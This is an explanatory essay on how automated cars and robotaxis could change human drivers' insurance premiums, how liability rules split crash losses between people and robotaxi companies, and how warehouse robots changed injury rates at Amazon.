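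New drivers may not know yet how good they are. *Asymmetric Information and Learning* (Cohen, 2005) used an Israeli insurer's records, including everything the insurer knew about its customers. The draft (Cohen, 2002) describes data on more than 200,000 policies over five years. Among new customers with less than three years of driving experience, Cohen also found no link between choosing a low deductible and making more claims. But among new customers with more experience, those who chose a low deductible had 36% more claims, and a link remained after she allowed for all the insurer's information. Because a low deductible also lets people claim for small dents, she counted only claims large enough for both groups to make.

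Later research did not settle whether this applies everywhere. *Asymmetric information in insurance* (Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, 2006) found a positive link in a French dataset, but studies in Quebec and Japan found little or no link. Cohen and Siegelman reasonably conclude that drivers have useful private information in some pools and lack it in others. A positive link can also come from moral hazard, because a driver with generous cover has less reason to be careful.

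Cohen's other findings are more relevant to automated cars. As the insurer learned about its customers over time, the link between cover and accidents eventually disappeared among those who stayed. Those who left tended to have bad claims records, which they could hide from a new insurer because Israeli insurers didn't share them. So the riskiest drivers may be the first to leave if they have the most to escape from. Robotaxis offer drivers with bad records an even better escape, because the fare doesn't depend on how they drive.

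Jin and Vasserman studied a case closer to the departure of safe drivers. A large American insurer invited new customers to plug in a device that tracked their driving for up to six months, in return for possible discounts. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Drivers who accepted became 30% safer while the device was on, which explains 64% of the gap between them and the drivers who refused. Most of the rest arose because safer drivers were more willing to accept.

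The safer drivers were therefore separating themselves from the others, yet the pool of unmonitored drivers did not collapse. Few people accepted monitoring, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked it as much as losing $93. Competition also stopped the insurer from raising prices for those who refused, since they could switch to another insurer. Many customers were slow to switch even when it would have saved them money, and the average one gave up $284 a year by not taking a competitor's better offer. This suggests that the pool of human drivers would also shrink slowly. But people who put up with a poor insurance deal might still give up their cars for other reasons, such as parking.

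### Who is likely to switch first?

Either risky or safe drivers could switch to self-driving cars first. People who pay high premiums because they are young or have had crashes gain the most from switching, as do people who would otherwise drive home drunk and lose their licence. If they switch first, the remaining drivers benefit because they are cheaper to insure as a group and meet fewer dangerous drivers on the road.

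On the other hand, cautious people may drive carefully and also be the most eager to buy a safer car. Cohen and Siegelman review a study of nursing-home insurance which found that some people bought it because they expected to need care, and others because they were cautious, and the cautious buyers were also healthier. As a group, the buyers were no riskier than everyone else. Drivers who switch could likewise be a mix of risky and careful people, and the average cost of insuring the remaining drivers would then hardly change.

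People who drive very little may also give up their cars early, since a car that mostly sits in a garage is poor value once robotaxis are cheap. They have few crashes a year, even if they crash as often per mile as other drivers, so in a pool with one annual premium, they cost less to insure than most members. Their departure would raise the average annual cost. Charging by the mile would prevent this, because each person would pay for her own driving.

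Income could matter as much as driving skill. If early automated cars are expensive, the people who keep driving will include many who can't afford one. Insurers that use credit records may already charge these drivers more than their driving justifies, and they would be the least able to avoid a rising premium. Waymo's public data do not show which drivers are switching first.

### Repairs, overhead and compulsory cover

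A 19% fall in crashes cuts costs by 19% only if the average claim stays the same size. But newer cars carry sensors and cameras that make them more expensive to repair, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's review. If the average claim grows by 24%, the saving disappears. The price of new cars in the United States has risen by 22% since 2019, and car insurance premiums rose by more than 43% in "the past few years", according to sources quoted in the review. Robotaxis are far too rare to have caused these increases. People who keep driving could easily pay more than they do today and still pay less than they would have without automated cars.

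Automated cars may be more expensive to hit than other cars. If a driver causes a crash with one, her liability insurance, which covers harm to other people and their property, has to pay for its damaged sensors. But in the encounter model, people have so few crashes with AI vehicles that human drivers' total costs would rise only if the average such crash cost more than 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one. A minor crash that destroys an expensive sensor might pass that threshold, but a crash that injures someone probably wouldn't, because medical costs don't depend on the other car's sensors.

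Claims also account for only part of the premium. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study paid an average of $632 every six months, while their claims averaged $323. If the rest of the premium stayed the same, a 19% fall in claims would lower the bill by about 10%.

Some of an insurer's costs, such as computer systems and advertising, don't shrink when customers leave. Suppose the insurer with 100 drivers also has fixed costs of $20,000 a year, or $200 per driver. With 60 drivers left, the fixed costs would be $333 per driver. If equal numbers of low-cost and high-cost drivers switched, the full premium would fall from $1,200 to $1,141, a saving of 5% instead of the 19% without fixed costs. If only low-cost drivers switched, it would rise to $1,357. A real insurer could limit this increase in cost per driver by cutting staff, merging with a competitor or insuring the automated cars as well.

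Compulsory cover limits the spiral. In all the states that Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers must have liability insurance, with a minimum between $25,000 and $100,000. A careful driver who dislikes the average premium can't legally drop this cover and keep driving. She can change insurers, buy only the minimum, or give up driving, and automated cars make that last option easier.

A driver can also break the law by going uninsured. The share of American drivers without insurance rose from 11% in 2019 to 14% in 2022, according to J.P. Morgan figures quoted in the actuarial review. Insured drivers pay part of the cost when an uninsured driver hits them, so each person who drops out makes cover slightly more expensive for the others, which can lead more of them to drop out. Those who drop out stay on the road, and their victims may have trouble getting compensation.

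Robotaxi companies have to carry much more insurance than private drivers. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 states regulate how much liability insurance autonomous vehicles must carry. Arkansas requires at least $750,000, while California requires $5 million. When someone gives up their car for robotaxis, the fleet's policy covers their trips, and it can usually pay far more than their own policy could to anyone the car injures.

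### Half price for automated miles

People can keep driving and still have their safest miles priced separately. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving system is engaged, Insurance Journal reported. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. The policy started in Arizona and Oregon and reached Colorado in June, according to *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026). In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older hardware.

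Lemonade uses data from the car to identify which miles the system drove, and charges 50% less for those than for manual miles, which cost the normal price. It justifies the discount with Tesla's figures, which show 52% fewer crashes overall with the system on. But the reduction is 63% away from highways and only 14% on them, so someone who uses the system only on highways gets 50% off those miles for a 14% reduction in crashes.

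Because drivers choose when to engage the system, there is a selection problem among miles. Suppose a Tesla owner drives 5,000 easy miles a year, which cost 4 cents each to insure, and 5,000 hard miles, which cost 12 cents each. At a flat 8 cents per mile, she pays $800, which equals her expected claims. If she then uses the system only on the easy miles, where it prevents 14% of crashes, her expected claims fall by $28, to $772, but her bill falls by $200, to $600.

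If most customers did this, the insurer would have to charge about 10.3 cents per manual mile to break even while keeping automated miles at half price. An owner who drove both kinds of mile by hand would then pay about $1,030 for $800 of expected claims, and the extra $230 would cover the discount on other people's easy miles.

Lemonade could avoid this by pricing highway and city miles separately, which the detailed data from the car should make possible. It also has to decide how to classify a crash that happens a few seconds after the driver takes over from the system. If such crashes count as manual, automated miles look safer than they are and manual miles look more dangerous. Tesla's overall figure could be misleading for the same reason if drivers tend to switch the system off when the road gets difficult.

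If automated miles cost half as much to insure, Lemonade can discount them by 50% without raising other drivers' premiums. If the discount is larger than the saving, either Lemonade's shareholders or its other customers pay the difference. Lemonade expects to lower the automated rate further as Tesla updates its software.

Tesla's own insurance business could separate its customers from other drivers more completely. In September 2026, New York regulators rejected its application to sell car insurance there because only Teslas would have been eligible, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). If Tesla drivers do cost less to insure, an insurer that covers only them would remove them from the pool other drivers share.

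### Claims against driverless cars

For robotaxis, an insurer can look at claims instead of the manufacturer's crash rates. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes research with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 9 liability claims for property damage and 2 for injuries. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. They were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to cars from 2018 to 2021 with modern safety equipment, so the result doesn't depend on including older cars.

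The human figures come from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, the first study in this series, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, adjusted the human figures by zip code because drivers in some neighbourhoods have more claims than drivers in others.

There were only two injury claims, and both were still open when Waymo published the results. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99% for injury claims and from about 78% to 95% for property damage claims. Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far, so a new claims study could be much more precise.

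Liability claims roughly indicate who was at fault, so they are more useful for setting Waymo's premiums than for predicting what human drivers will pay. When somebody rear-ends a stationary Waymo, the claim normally goes to that person's insurer and doesn't appear in Waymo's total. Human drivers' premiums therefore depend on how well Waymo avoids crashes that people cause. IIHS's estimate of 40% fewer hits from behind is uncertain. If that reduction applied to all crashes between people and AI vehicles, human drivers' crash rate would fall by 13% at a 40% AI share, instead of 19%.

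### How soon would premiums change?

Insurers set prices mostly from past claims, which works badly for robotaxis because they have driven in only a few cities and each software update may change how they drive (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims are a fair guide to next year's.

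Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, deal with scarce data by mixing a group's own record with the average of similar groups:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average of all groups

The weight Z, between 0 and 1, grows as the group gains experience. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas over 116 million miles, and found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for individual cities. Suppose a city has had 4 crashes per million miles and the average for all cities is 6. With a weight of 0.46, the insurer should expect about 5.1 crashes per million miles, and with a weight of 0.12, about 5.8. Because every weight is below 0.5, the insurer should still rely more on the average for all cities than on the city's own record.

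Human drivers' premiums will probably also lag behind any improvement in safety. Insurers need to see fewer claims before they can justify lower prices, and many American states have to approve rate changes. Competition between insurers should shorten the delay.

Any effect of robotaxis on current premiums would be hard to detect. At Waymo's 2023 share of driving in the Phoenix area, about one mile in 3,700, a human driver's crash rate in the encounter model falls by about 0.013%, which would take 13 cents off a $1,000 premium. Waymo drives much more there now, but even a hundred times that share would save only about $13. Premiums in some American states rose by 22% in 2024, according to the actuarial review, and a rise that large would easily hide such a saving. To detect it, researchers would need to compare claims from drivers in neighbourhoods with many robotaxis and in those with few,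 while tracking who gives up their car and how much those people used to cost insurers.

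## Who has to pay when a person and a machine collide?

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a driver following too closely runs into the robotaxi. Her neck injury costs her $30,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A court would consider her 70% responsible, because she left too little room, and the robotaxi company 30%, because a careful driver would not have braked for a bag. The table shows how the main liability rules would divide her loss.

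| Rule | What decides the payment | Driver bears | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negligence | Whether the company was careless | $0 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | A careless claimant gets nothing | $30,000 | $0 |
| Comparative fault | Each side's share of responsibility | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Strict liability | Whether the company's car caused the harm, however careful the company was | $0 | $30,000 |
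| Product liability | Whether a defect in the car caused the harm | $0 to $30,000 | $0 to $30,000 |
| No-fault cover | Nothing about fault | $0 | $0 (her own insurer pays) |

Under product liability, the driver would have to show that braking for a bag was a defect, which could require expensive experts. Under no-fault cover, her own insurer pays up to her policy limit, so its customers bear the cost. (The platoon model used "no-fault" for a different rule, under which the two drivers split the loss.) Lawmakers can also combine rules. For example, strict liability with a contributory negligence defence would leave this driver with the whole $30,000 loss but fully compensate a careful driver.

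### One payment and two incentives

Liability also gives people a reason to prevent crashes. But as Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's red-light example showed, no division of the damages makes both sides bear the whole cost of a crash, because every dollar the company pays the driver gives the company more reason to be careful and the driver less.

Negligence rules partly solve this problem. If a company can avoid liability by taking proper care, it will usually do so. The driver then bears her own loss, so she has a reason to be careful too. But this works only for precautions a court can check. A court can find out whether a driver was speeding, but it would struggle to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. Negligence rules also do little to discourage unnecessary driving, because a careful driver who covers twice the distance has more crashes without being negligent.

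*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) proposes that each side should pay the state instead of the other side. In its example, two people in automated cars collide and each loses $25,000, so the crash costs $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other $25,000. These payments cancel out, leaving each person $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. If each instead pays $25,000 to the state and bears their own loss, each faces the full $50,000 cost of the crash.

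For a person choosing how much to spend on a safer car, the difference is

own cost under ordinary strict liability = x + N × h

cost to everyone = x + N × 2h

where x is the spending on safety, N is the expected number of crashes and h is each side's loss. Suppose better brakes cost $400 and prevent one crash for every 100 cars that have them. They save society $500 per car (1% × $50,000), so they are worth buying. But a buyer who bears only $25,000 per crash saves $250 and won't want them. If she also had to pay the state, she would save $500 and buy them.

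Making the manufacturer strictly liable to the other party doesn't help in this model, because the manufacturer passes the cost to its customers through a fee per mile. The fee covers the other party's losses, but customers are compensated for their own, so they still face only half the cost. If the manufacturer pays the state instead, its customers face the full cost, so they choose safer cars and travel fewer miles.

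Shavell's criticism of ordinary strict liability applies best to collisions between two occupied cars with similar losses. When an empty robotaxi hits a pedestrian, she suffers nearly all the harm, so a company that compensates her already pays nearly the full cost. Shavell accepts that when one side suffers most of the harm, strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well.

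Shavell's proposal would also leave an injured pedestrian with no compensation from the company. He replies that people can insure themselves against injury, which costs less than going to court. That is reasonable for a driver with good insurance, but a cyclist with none would bear the whole loss. Both sides would also have a reason to hide a crash, since together they would save $50,000 by not reporting it. Automated cars record their movements, so the state could require automatic reports, but this would be much harder for an old car or a bicycle.

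### Leaving the manufacturer with the rest

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes keeping compensation for victims but making the manufacturer responsible for accidents in which no person was careless. This rule, called manufacturer residual liability, covers the manufacturer, the robot's operator and a victim who is neither.

- If only the operator was careless, the operator pays.
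- If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss.
- If both were careless, the payment depends on which negligence rule the law uses.
- If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if its robot had no defect.

An earlier draft, *Liability for Robots* (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car whose software has no record that one stretch of road is unusually slippery. The missing information probably wouldn't count as a defect under ordinary product liability. Under residual liability, the manufacturer would pay for a crash there if the people involved had been careful, so it would have a reason to develop cars that share the information they collect about dangerous roads.

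In the model, expected accident losses are A ÷ r, where r is the manufacturer's spending on research and A depends on how much people use the robots, how careful everyone is and how much harm an accident does. Suppose A is 100, with money in millions of dollars. A manufacturer that pays all the losses minimises its total cost, r + 100 ÷ r, by spending $10 million on research, which leaves $10 million of accident losses. If it paid only a quarter of the losses, it would spend $5 million on research, and the losses would be $20 million. The manufacturer would save money, but the total cost of research and accidents would rise from $20 million to $25 million.

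Only one party can bear this remaining liability, so the others may use robots too much or go near them too often. Manufacturers can correct this for operators by charging for use, for example by the mile, but they cannot charge a passing cyclist. Guerra and colleagues therefore describe the rule as second-best. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet observed how it works in practice.

The main model assumes that a person has some control over the robot. For a fully driverless car, the rule makes the manufacturer strictly liable, with a contributory negligence defence. In the plastic bag crash, the company would pay nothing because the human driver behind its car was following too closely, even though the car braked for no good reason. The model predicts that everybody will respond to the rule by taking proper care, which would eliminate such cases. In practice, people often run into stationary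 robotaxis, so human drivers would bear a large part of the remaining loss.

### When liability changes which cars people buy

A stricter liability rule can make each automated car safer and still cause more crashes if it also makes the cars too expensive for many buyers. Di and colleagues take the number of automated cars as given, but *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) models buyers who choose between automated and human-driven cars. In the model, a lawmaker first sets the share of the damage caused by automated cars that the manufacturer must pay, and the owner pays the rest. The manufacturer then sets the price and safety of its cars, and buyers respond.

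Making the manufacturer pay a larger share of the damage leads it to invest more in safety. But the manufacturer also raises the price of its cars, so more people keep driving themselves and collisions between human drivers become more common. To minimise crashes, the lawmaker should give the manufacturer no liability if safety is cheap to improve, because the manufacturer will build a very safe car anyway. If safety is expensive, the manufacturer should pay for all the damage its cars cause. Between these extremes, it should pay for part of the damage.

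In the invented town from the encounter model, the average vehicle has 2.45 crash involvements per million miles when half the vehicles are automated. If a stricter rule reduced sales enough to cut that share to 40%, the average would rise to 2.91. All crash rates involving automated cars would then have to fall by about 53% to bring the average back to 2.45.

In the model, moving liability from owners to the manufacturer raises the manufacturer's costs by more than it saves buyers, because buyers never expected to pay the full cost of a crash. Their insurance may not cover all the damage, and some have too little money to pay the rest. In the simulations, an owner responsible for 12 units of damage pays only about 10.7. Buyers therefore value the lower liability at less than the resulting price increase.

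Safer automated cars also protect people who keep driving, which makes human-driven cars more attractive to buy. In the model, making automated cars safer beyond a certain point therefore reduces their sales.

Dawid and colleagues also describe two earlier models in which buyers choose whether to get an automated car. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) examined how liability affects when a company launches automated cars and how quickly the cars spread. De Chiara and colleagues (2021) compared liability rules when people who choose an automated car face no liability themselves.

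The 2024 results depend on invented numbers, a fixed total number of cars and a single manufacturer of automated ones. They also show how to minimise the total cost of crashes and road technology, regardless of who bears it. A rule with no manufacturer liability could prevent more crashes but leave an injured cyclist to claim from an owner who can't pay. With robotaxis, a company such as Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the fleet, so it would pay most of the cost however the law divided liability between manufacturer and owner. Riders would in turn pay through higher fares.

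### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Britain chose to compensate victims first and settle responsibility later. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay anyone who is hurt, including the person in charge of the vehicle. The injured person doesn't have to find a fault in the software. The insurer can then recover money from anyone else who was legally responsible, such as another driver or the manufacturer.

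The rule also applies when the automated vehicle caused only part of the accident. If the plastic bag crash happened in Britain and hurt a passenger in the automated vehicle, the insurer would have to pay her in full and could then claim against the driver behind. If the crash hurt the driver behind, the insurer could reduce that driver's compensation because of her own carelessness. A 70% reduction would leave her with £9,000 of a £30,000 loss. So that this reduction can be calculated, the Act requires courts to treat the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

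An owner who changes the software against the policy's terms, or fails to install an update they should know is critical for safety, can lose their own cover. The insurer still has to pay other people who are injured, but can then try to recover the money from the owner. If the owner can't pay, the insurer bears the loss instead of the victim.

The Act applies only to vehicles on an official list, and only while nobody needs to control or monitor them, so it excludes driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The insurer doesn't have to pay the person in charge if the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car drive itself at the wrong time. If a human driver alone causes a crash with an automated car, ordinary negligence rules apply.

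The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the approval and monitoring of automated vehicles, the licensing of operators, accident investigations and penalties, but leaves most of the detail to later regulations (Clyde & Co, *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads*, 2025). The first major regulations let companies apply for permits to carry passengers. Lightwood announced them in April (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), and they took effect on 15 May (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*).

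The UK government also consulted on the wider system between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* sets 2027 as the target for implementing the full Act. A company can therefore seek a passenger permit in late 2026, before much of the system for approving and investigating automated vehicles is in place.

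### Different answers in different American states

In the United States, state law mostly decides who pays, so the same robotaxi crash can have different results in different states. In California and Arizona, the driver in the plastic bag crash could recover 30% of her loss, or $9,000, even though she was mostly at fault. Texas and Georgia bar claims by people who were mostly at fault, so she would recover nothing there. Maryland and Virginia generally bar a claim if the injured person's negligence contributed to the crash at all. In states with no-fault insurance, such as Michigan and New York, her own policy would first pay at least some of her medical bills and lost wages.

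States also have to decide who counts as the driver of a driverless car. *Liability for Robots* cites Nebraska, whose legal definition of a driver is broad enough to include an electrical system that navigates a vehicle. Since July 2026, California law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice could help an injured person show that the car did something wrong, but it doesn't determine who pays for a crash.

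Courts have more experience with cars that a person must supervise. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. The verdict offers little guidance on crashes involving cars with no driver to share the blame.

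Robotaxi fleets may face higher insurance minimums partly for political reasons. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, suggests that states can require more insurance from a few companies than from private motorists, since 92% of American households have a vehicle and might resist paying for higher minimums.

### When the driver at fault can't pay

The low insurance minimums for private motorists matter most when the human driver is at fault. Suppose a driver runs into a robotaxi and its passenger suffers $150,000 of harm. The driver has $25,000 of liability insurance and no savings. A court holds the driver 90% responsible and the robotaxi company 10%, because its car stopped too suddenly.

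| | Each pays only its own share | Company must cover what the driver can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's insurer | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Robotaxi company | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| Passenger's uncompensated loss | $110,000 | $0 |

If the court found the company blameless, the company would owe nothing under either rule, and the passenger would be $125,000 short. Under the second rule, a finding that the company was 10% responsible is worth $125,000 to her, so her lawyer has a strong reason to look for a mistake by the company. Arizona generally uses the first rule. California uses the second for financial losses such as medical bills and the first for pain and suffering.

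The passenger may have other ways to cover the shortfall. Uninsured or underinsured motorist cover pays when the driver at fault has no insurance or too little. She might have it through her own car insurance, or the robotaxi company might have bought it for its riders. Health insurance could pay for her treatment but wouldn't replace her wages. A rider who has given up her car may also have lost her own motorist cover, and would then depend more on the fleet's.

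In the 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco, the driver who first hit the pedestrian fled and couldn't be made to pay. Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged her, reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. If the robotaxi had stopped without touching her, she might have had no company to claim compensation from.

Britain leaves fewer injured people in this position. Compulsory motor insurance there has no upper limit for injuries, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Insured motorists ultimately pay for this through their premiums.

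### Who has the recording?

After an ordinary crash, a court may have to choose between two drivers' memories. A robotaxi records the crash from several angles, so its owner usually has much better evidence than the other side. One driver claimed that a Zoox robotaxi had hit his hand when it struck his car door. According to Understanding AI, Zoox replied that its camera footage clearly showed no contact with him.

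Better evidence should make the result more accurate and will sometimes help the human. But the company gets the recording first and can decide whether to publish it, settle quietly or fight the claim. An injured person can demand the data in a lawsuit, but hiring a lawyer and an expert may cost more than a small claim is worth. Public crash reports don't always help. Tesla, for example, removes nearly all the important information from the public versions of its reports, including the description of what happened.

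The imbalance is greatest when the other person dies. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo as it turned into a parking lot, then fell into the path of another car and died. The motorcyclist can't dispute Waymo's account, so the family would have to rely on witnesses, physical evidence and Waymo's data.

Guerra and colleagues see the manufacturer's access to evidence as an advantage of their rule. A manufacturer that has to pay whenever nobody was careless will install recorders to prove carelessness, and people who know about the recorders will take more care. But the manufacturer would avoid paying if it could show that the other person was careless, so it would have little reason to look for evidence in that person's favour. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to keep the complete recording and share it promptly with everyone involved.

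### A lawful stop that nobody expected

Even a perfect recording may not settle who should pay when someone rear-ends a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly. Drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop, so the driver behind usually gets most of the blame. But a car that stops for no good reason can contribute to the crash without breaking any traffic rule.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask either whether a robotaxi's stop was lawful or whether a taxi driver would have stopped there. The two answers can conflict. In San Francisco, another vehicle hit a Waymo that was waiting in a no-stopping zone. The stop was probably unlawful, but a taxi driver might well have waited there too. The Waymo that braked for a possibly nonexistent emergency vehicle may have stopped lawfully, but a taxi driver probably wouldn't have stopped there.

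Comparing a self-driving car to a taxi better reflects what the driver behind could expect, but it would excuse dangerous habits that taxi drivers share. A company also has information that no taxi driver has. If it can see from thousands of trips that people often hit its cars after a certain kind of stop, and it doesn't change the software, a court could reasonably treat that as careless even if each stop was lawful.

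The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, in which an SUV pulled around a stopped Waymo and hit a pickup truck, also raises the question of whether a company should pay when nothing touched its car. In an American court, the truck's passengers would probably have to show that stopping in a freeway lane was negligent or caused by a defect, and that it helped cause the crash. Under the British Act, they could claim from the automated vehicle's insurer if the stop partly caused the crash. The insurer would then have to pursue the SUV's driver for the money.

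## What happened to workers' injuries when robots joined them?

A warehouse worker can spend ten hours a day beside robots, while a driver may pass a robotaxi for only a few seconds. Her employer sets the pace for both her and the robots, so the robots can change her risk of injury without touching her, by taking over some of her movements and changing how often she repeats the others.

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon. In its traditional warehouses, people often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on hard concrete, according to Anway, a law student who reviewed reports on the company's robots. In 2012, Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots carry whole racks of goods to people standing at fixed stations. "Pickers" take items off the racks for customers' orders, and "stowers" fill the racks with new stock. These workers no longer have to walk to the goods, but they still reach, bend and handle each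 item.

### Fewer severe injuries and more of the others

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack customers' orders. They compared sites with and without robots from 2016 to 2020, and linked robots to 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* counts an injury as severe if the worker misses days of work, and non-severe if she doesn't. Its examples of severe injuries are broken bones and bad falls, and its examples of non-severe ones are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. Robots probably prevent severe injuries by taking over long walks and heavy lifting.

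A non-severe injury can still be bad for the worker. American companies have to record an injury if it leads to missed days, lighter duties, a significant diagnosis or treatment beyond first aid, according to Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019). In 2020, Amazon's American sites recorded 13,676 injuries that put someone on light duty, and 890,484 days of light duty, according to *Primed for Pain* (2021) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four labour unions. That is about 65 days per injury, or fewer if the total includes light-duty days for people who first stayed at home.

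The category also depends on what the company does after the injury. A strained back counts as severe if the worker stays at home for a week, but as non-severe if her manager finds her a job she can do sitting down.

Burtch and colleagues also looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale. Injuries could rise then simply because more people are at work, many of them new. To separate this from the effect of robots, they made three comparisons at once: busy periods with ordinary ones, robotic sites with traditional ones, and sprains and strains with cuts, bruises and fractures. Suppose both kinds of injury rise by 20% at traditional sites during a sale, while at robotic sites cuts rise by 20% and sprains by 50%. Extra staff can't easily explain the additional sprains, because cuts would then have risen by more than 20% too.

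They did find a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic sites during these peaks. This is better evidence than the yearly comparison that pace causes injuries, because a constant difference in danger between sites wouldn't explain an increase during peaks. Longer shifts at robotic sites during the peaks still could, since tired people may strain their backs more often without cutting their hands more often.

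Other records also show large seasonal increases. *Packaging Pain* (2020), by the workers' rights group NELP, reports that the injury rate reached two and a half times its annual average about two weeks before Christmas. Sprains, strains and tears made up almost 75% of the recorded injuries. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, reported that Amazon had previously said recordable incidents did not increase at peak times.

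Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick two to three times as many items as at traditional sites. Some described burnout, and others said they would "zone out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, so the posts are better for understanding the work than for measuring how many people it harms.

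### Did total injuries rise?

The percentages alone don't show the overall effect, because a 40% fall in a common injury can outweigh a 77% rise in a rare one. The unions' analysis gives injury rates for Amazon warehouses that handle small and medium-sized items. The table groups these rates, in injuries per 100 full-time workers, using Burtch and colleagues' definitions.

| Year | Severe, no robots | Severe, robots | Non-severe, no robots | Non-severe, robots | Total, no robots | Total, robots |
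|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

If we apply Burtch and colleagues' percentages to the average site without robots over these four years, each 100 workers would have about 1.4 fewer severe injuries and 1.8 more non-severe ones a year, raising the total by about 7%. The result depends on the starting year: the total per 100 workers would fall from 5.5 to 5.1 using the 2018 rates, but rise from 5.3 to 6.7 using the 2020 rates. The total rises if severe injuries initially make up less than about two-thirds of all injuries.

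Robots may have slightly increased total injuries while making the typical injury less severe. Some workers would accept that trade, but a stower with permanent shoulder pain might not.

### Why others found more serious injuries at robotic sites

The actual injury rates at robotic sites look much worse than this calculation suggests. In 2017 and 2018, those sites had at least 60% more severe injuries than sites without robots, and in 2019 they still had 24% more. Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

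Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a serious injury. The unions include any injury that leads to missed work or light duty. By that definition, robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than the 5.1 at other sites. Amazon disputed Reveal's use of "serious injury" and said that the recovery time it gives workers had inflated the numbers. But the definition can't explain the whole difference, because the robotic sites had more severe injuries until 2020 even when we count only those that caused missed work.

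The choice of warehouses may also matter. The unions compared 46 robotic sites with 20 others, all handling small and medium-sized items. Burtch and colleagues studied 141 sites, which probably included warehouses for bulky goods. Few warehouses of that kind have robots, and their workers presumably do more heavy lifting, so including them would make robots look safer unless the analysis allowed for the difference.

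Amazon also introduced a "temporary light duty" programme for injured workers during the study. Between 2018 and 2020, its rate of light-duty injuries more than doubled while its rate of lost-time injuries fell. Injuries with missed days fell by 73% at robotic sites over those two years, compared with 43% at the others. If robotic sites used the programme more, some of the apparent shift from severe to non-severe injuries came from managers finding people lighter work rather than from the robots. In the table, 2020 is the only year that resembles Burtch and colleagues' result, with fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones at robotic sites.

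The rise in non-severe injuries is the more reliable of the paper's two findings, because robotic sites had more of these injuries in all four years of the unions' data. The 40% fall in severe injuries depends more on how the comparison is made. It could still be real, because statistical models can adjust for differences that simple averages ignore.

None of these studies assigned robots at random. Amazon decided which warehouses got them, and it may have chosen busier sites or ones with newer staff. Comparing the same warehouse before and after robots arrived avoids some of this problem. At Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived, according to Reveal's figures quoted by Anway. But this is one site, and injury rates were also rising across the company.

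Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the difference in total injuries had already shrunk from 44% in 2019 to about 15% in 2020, and by then robotic sites had fewer lost-time injuries.

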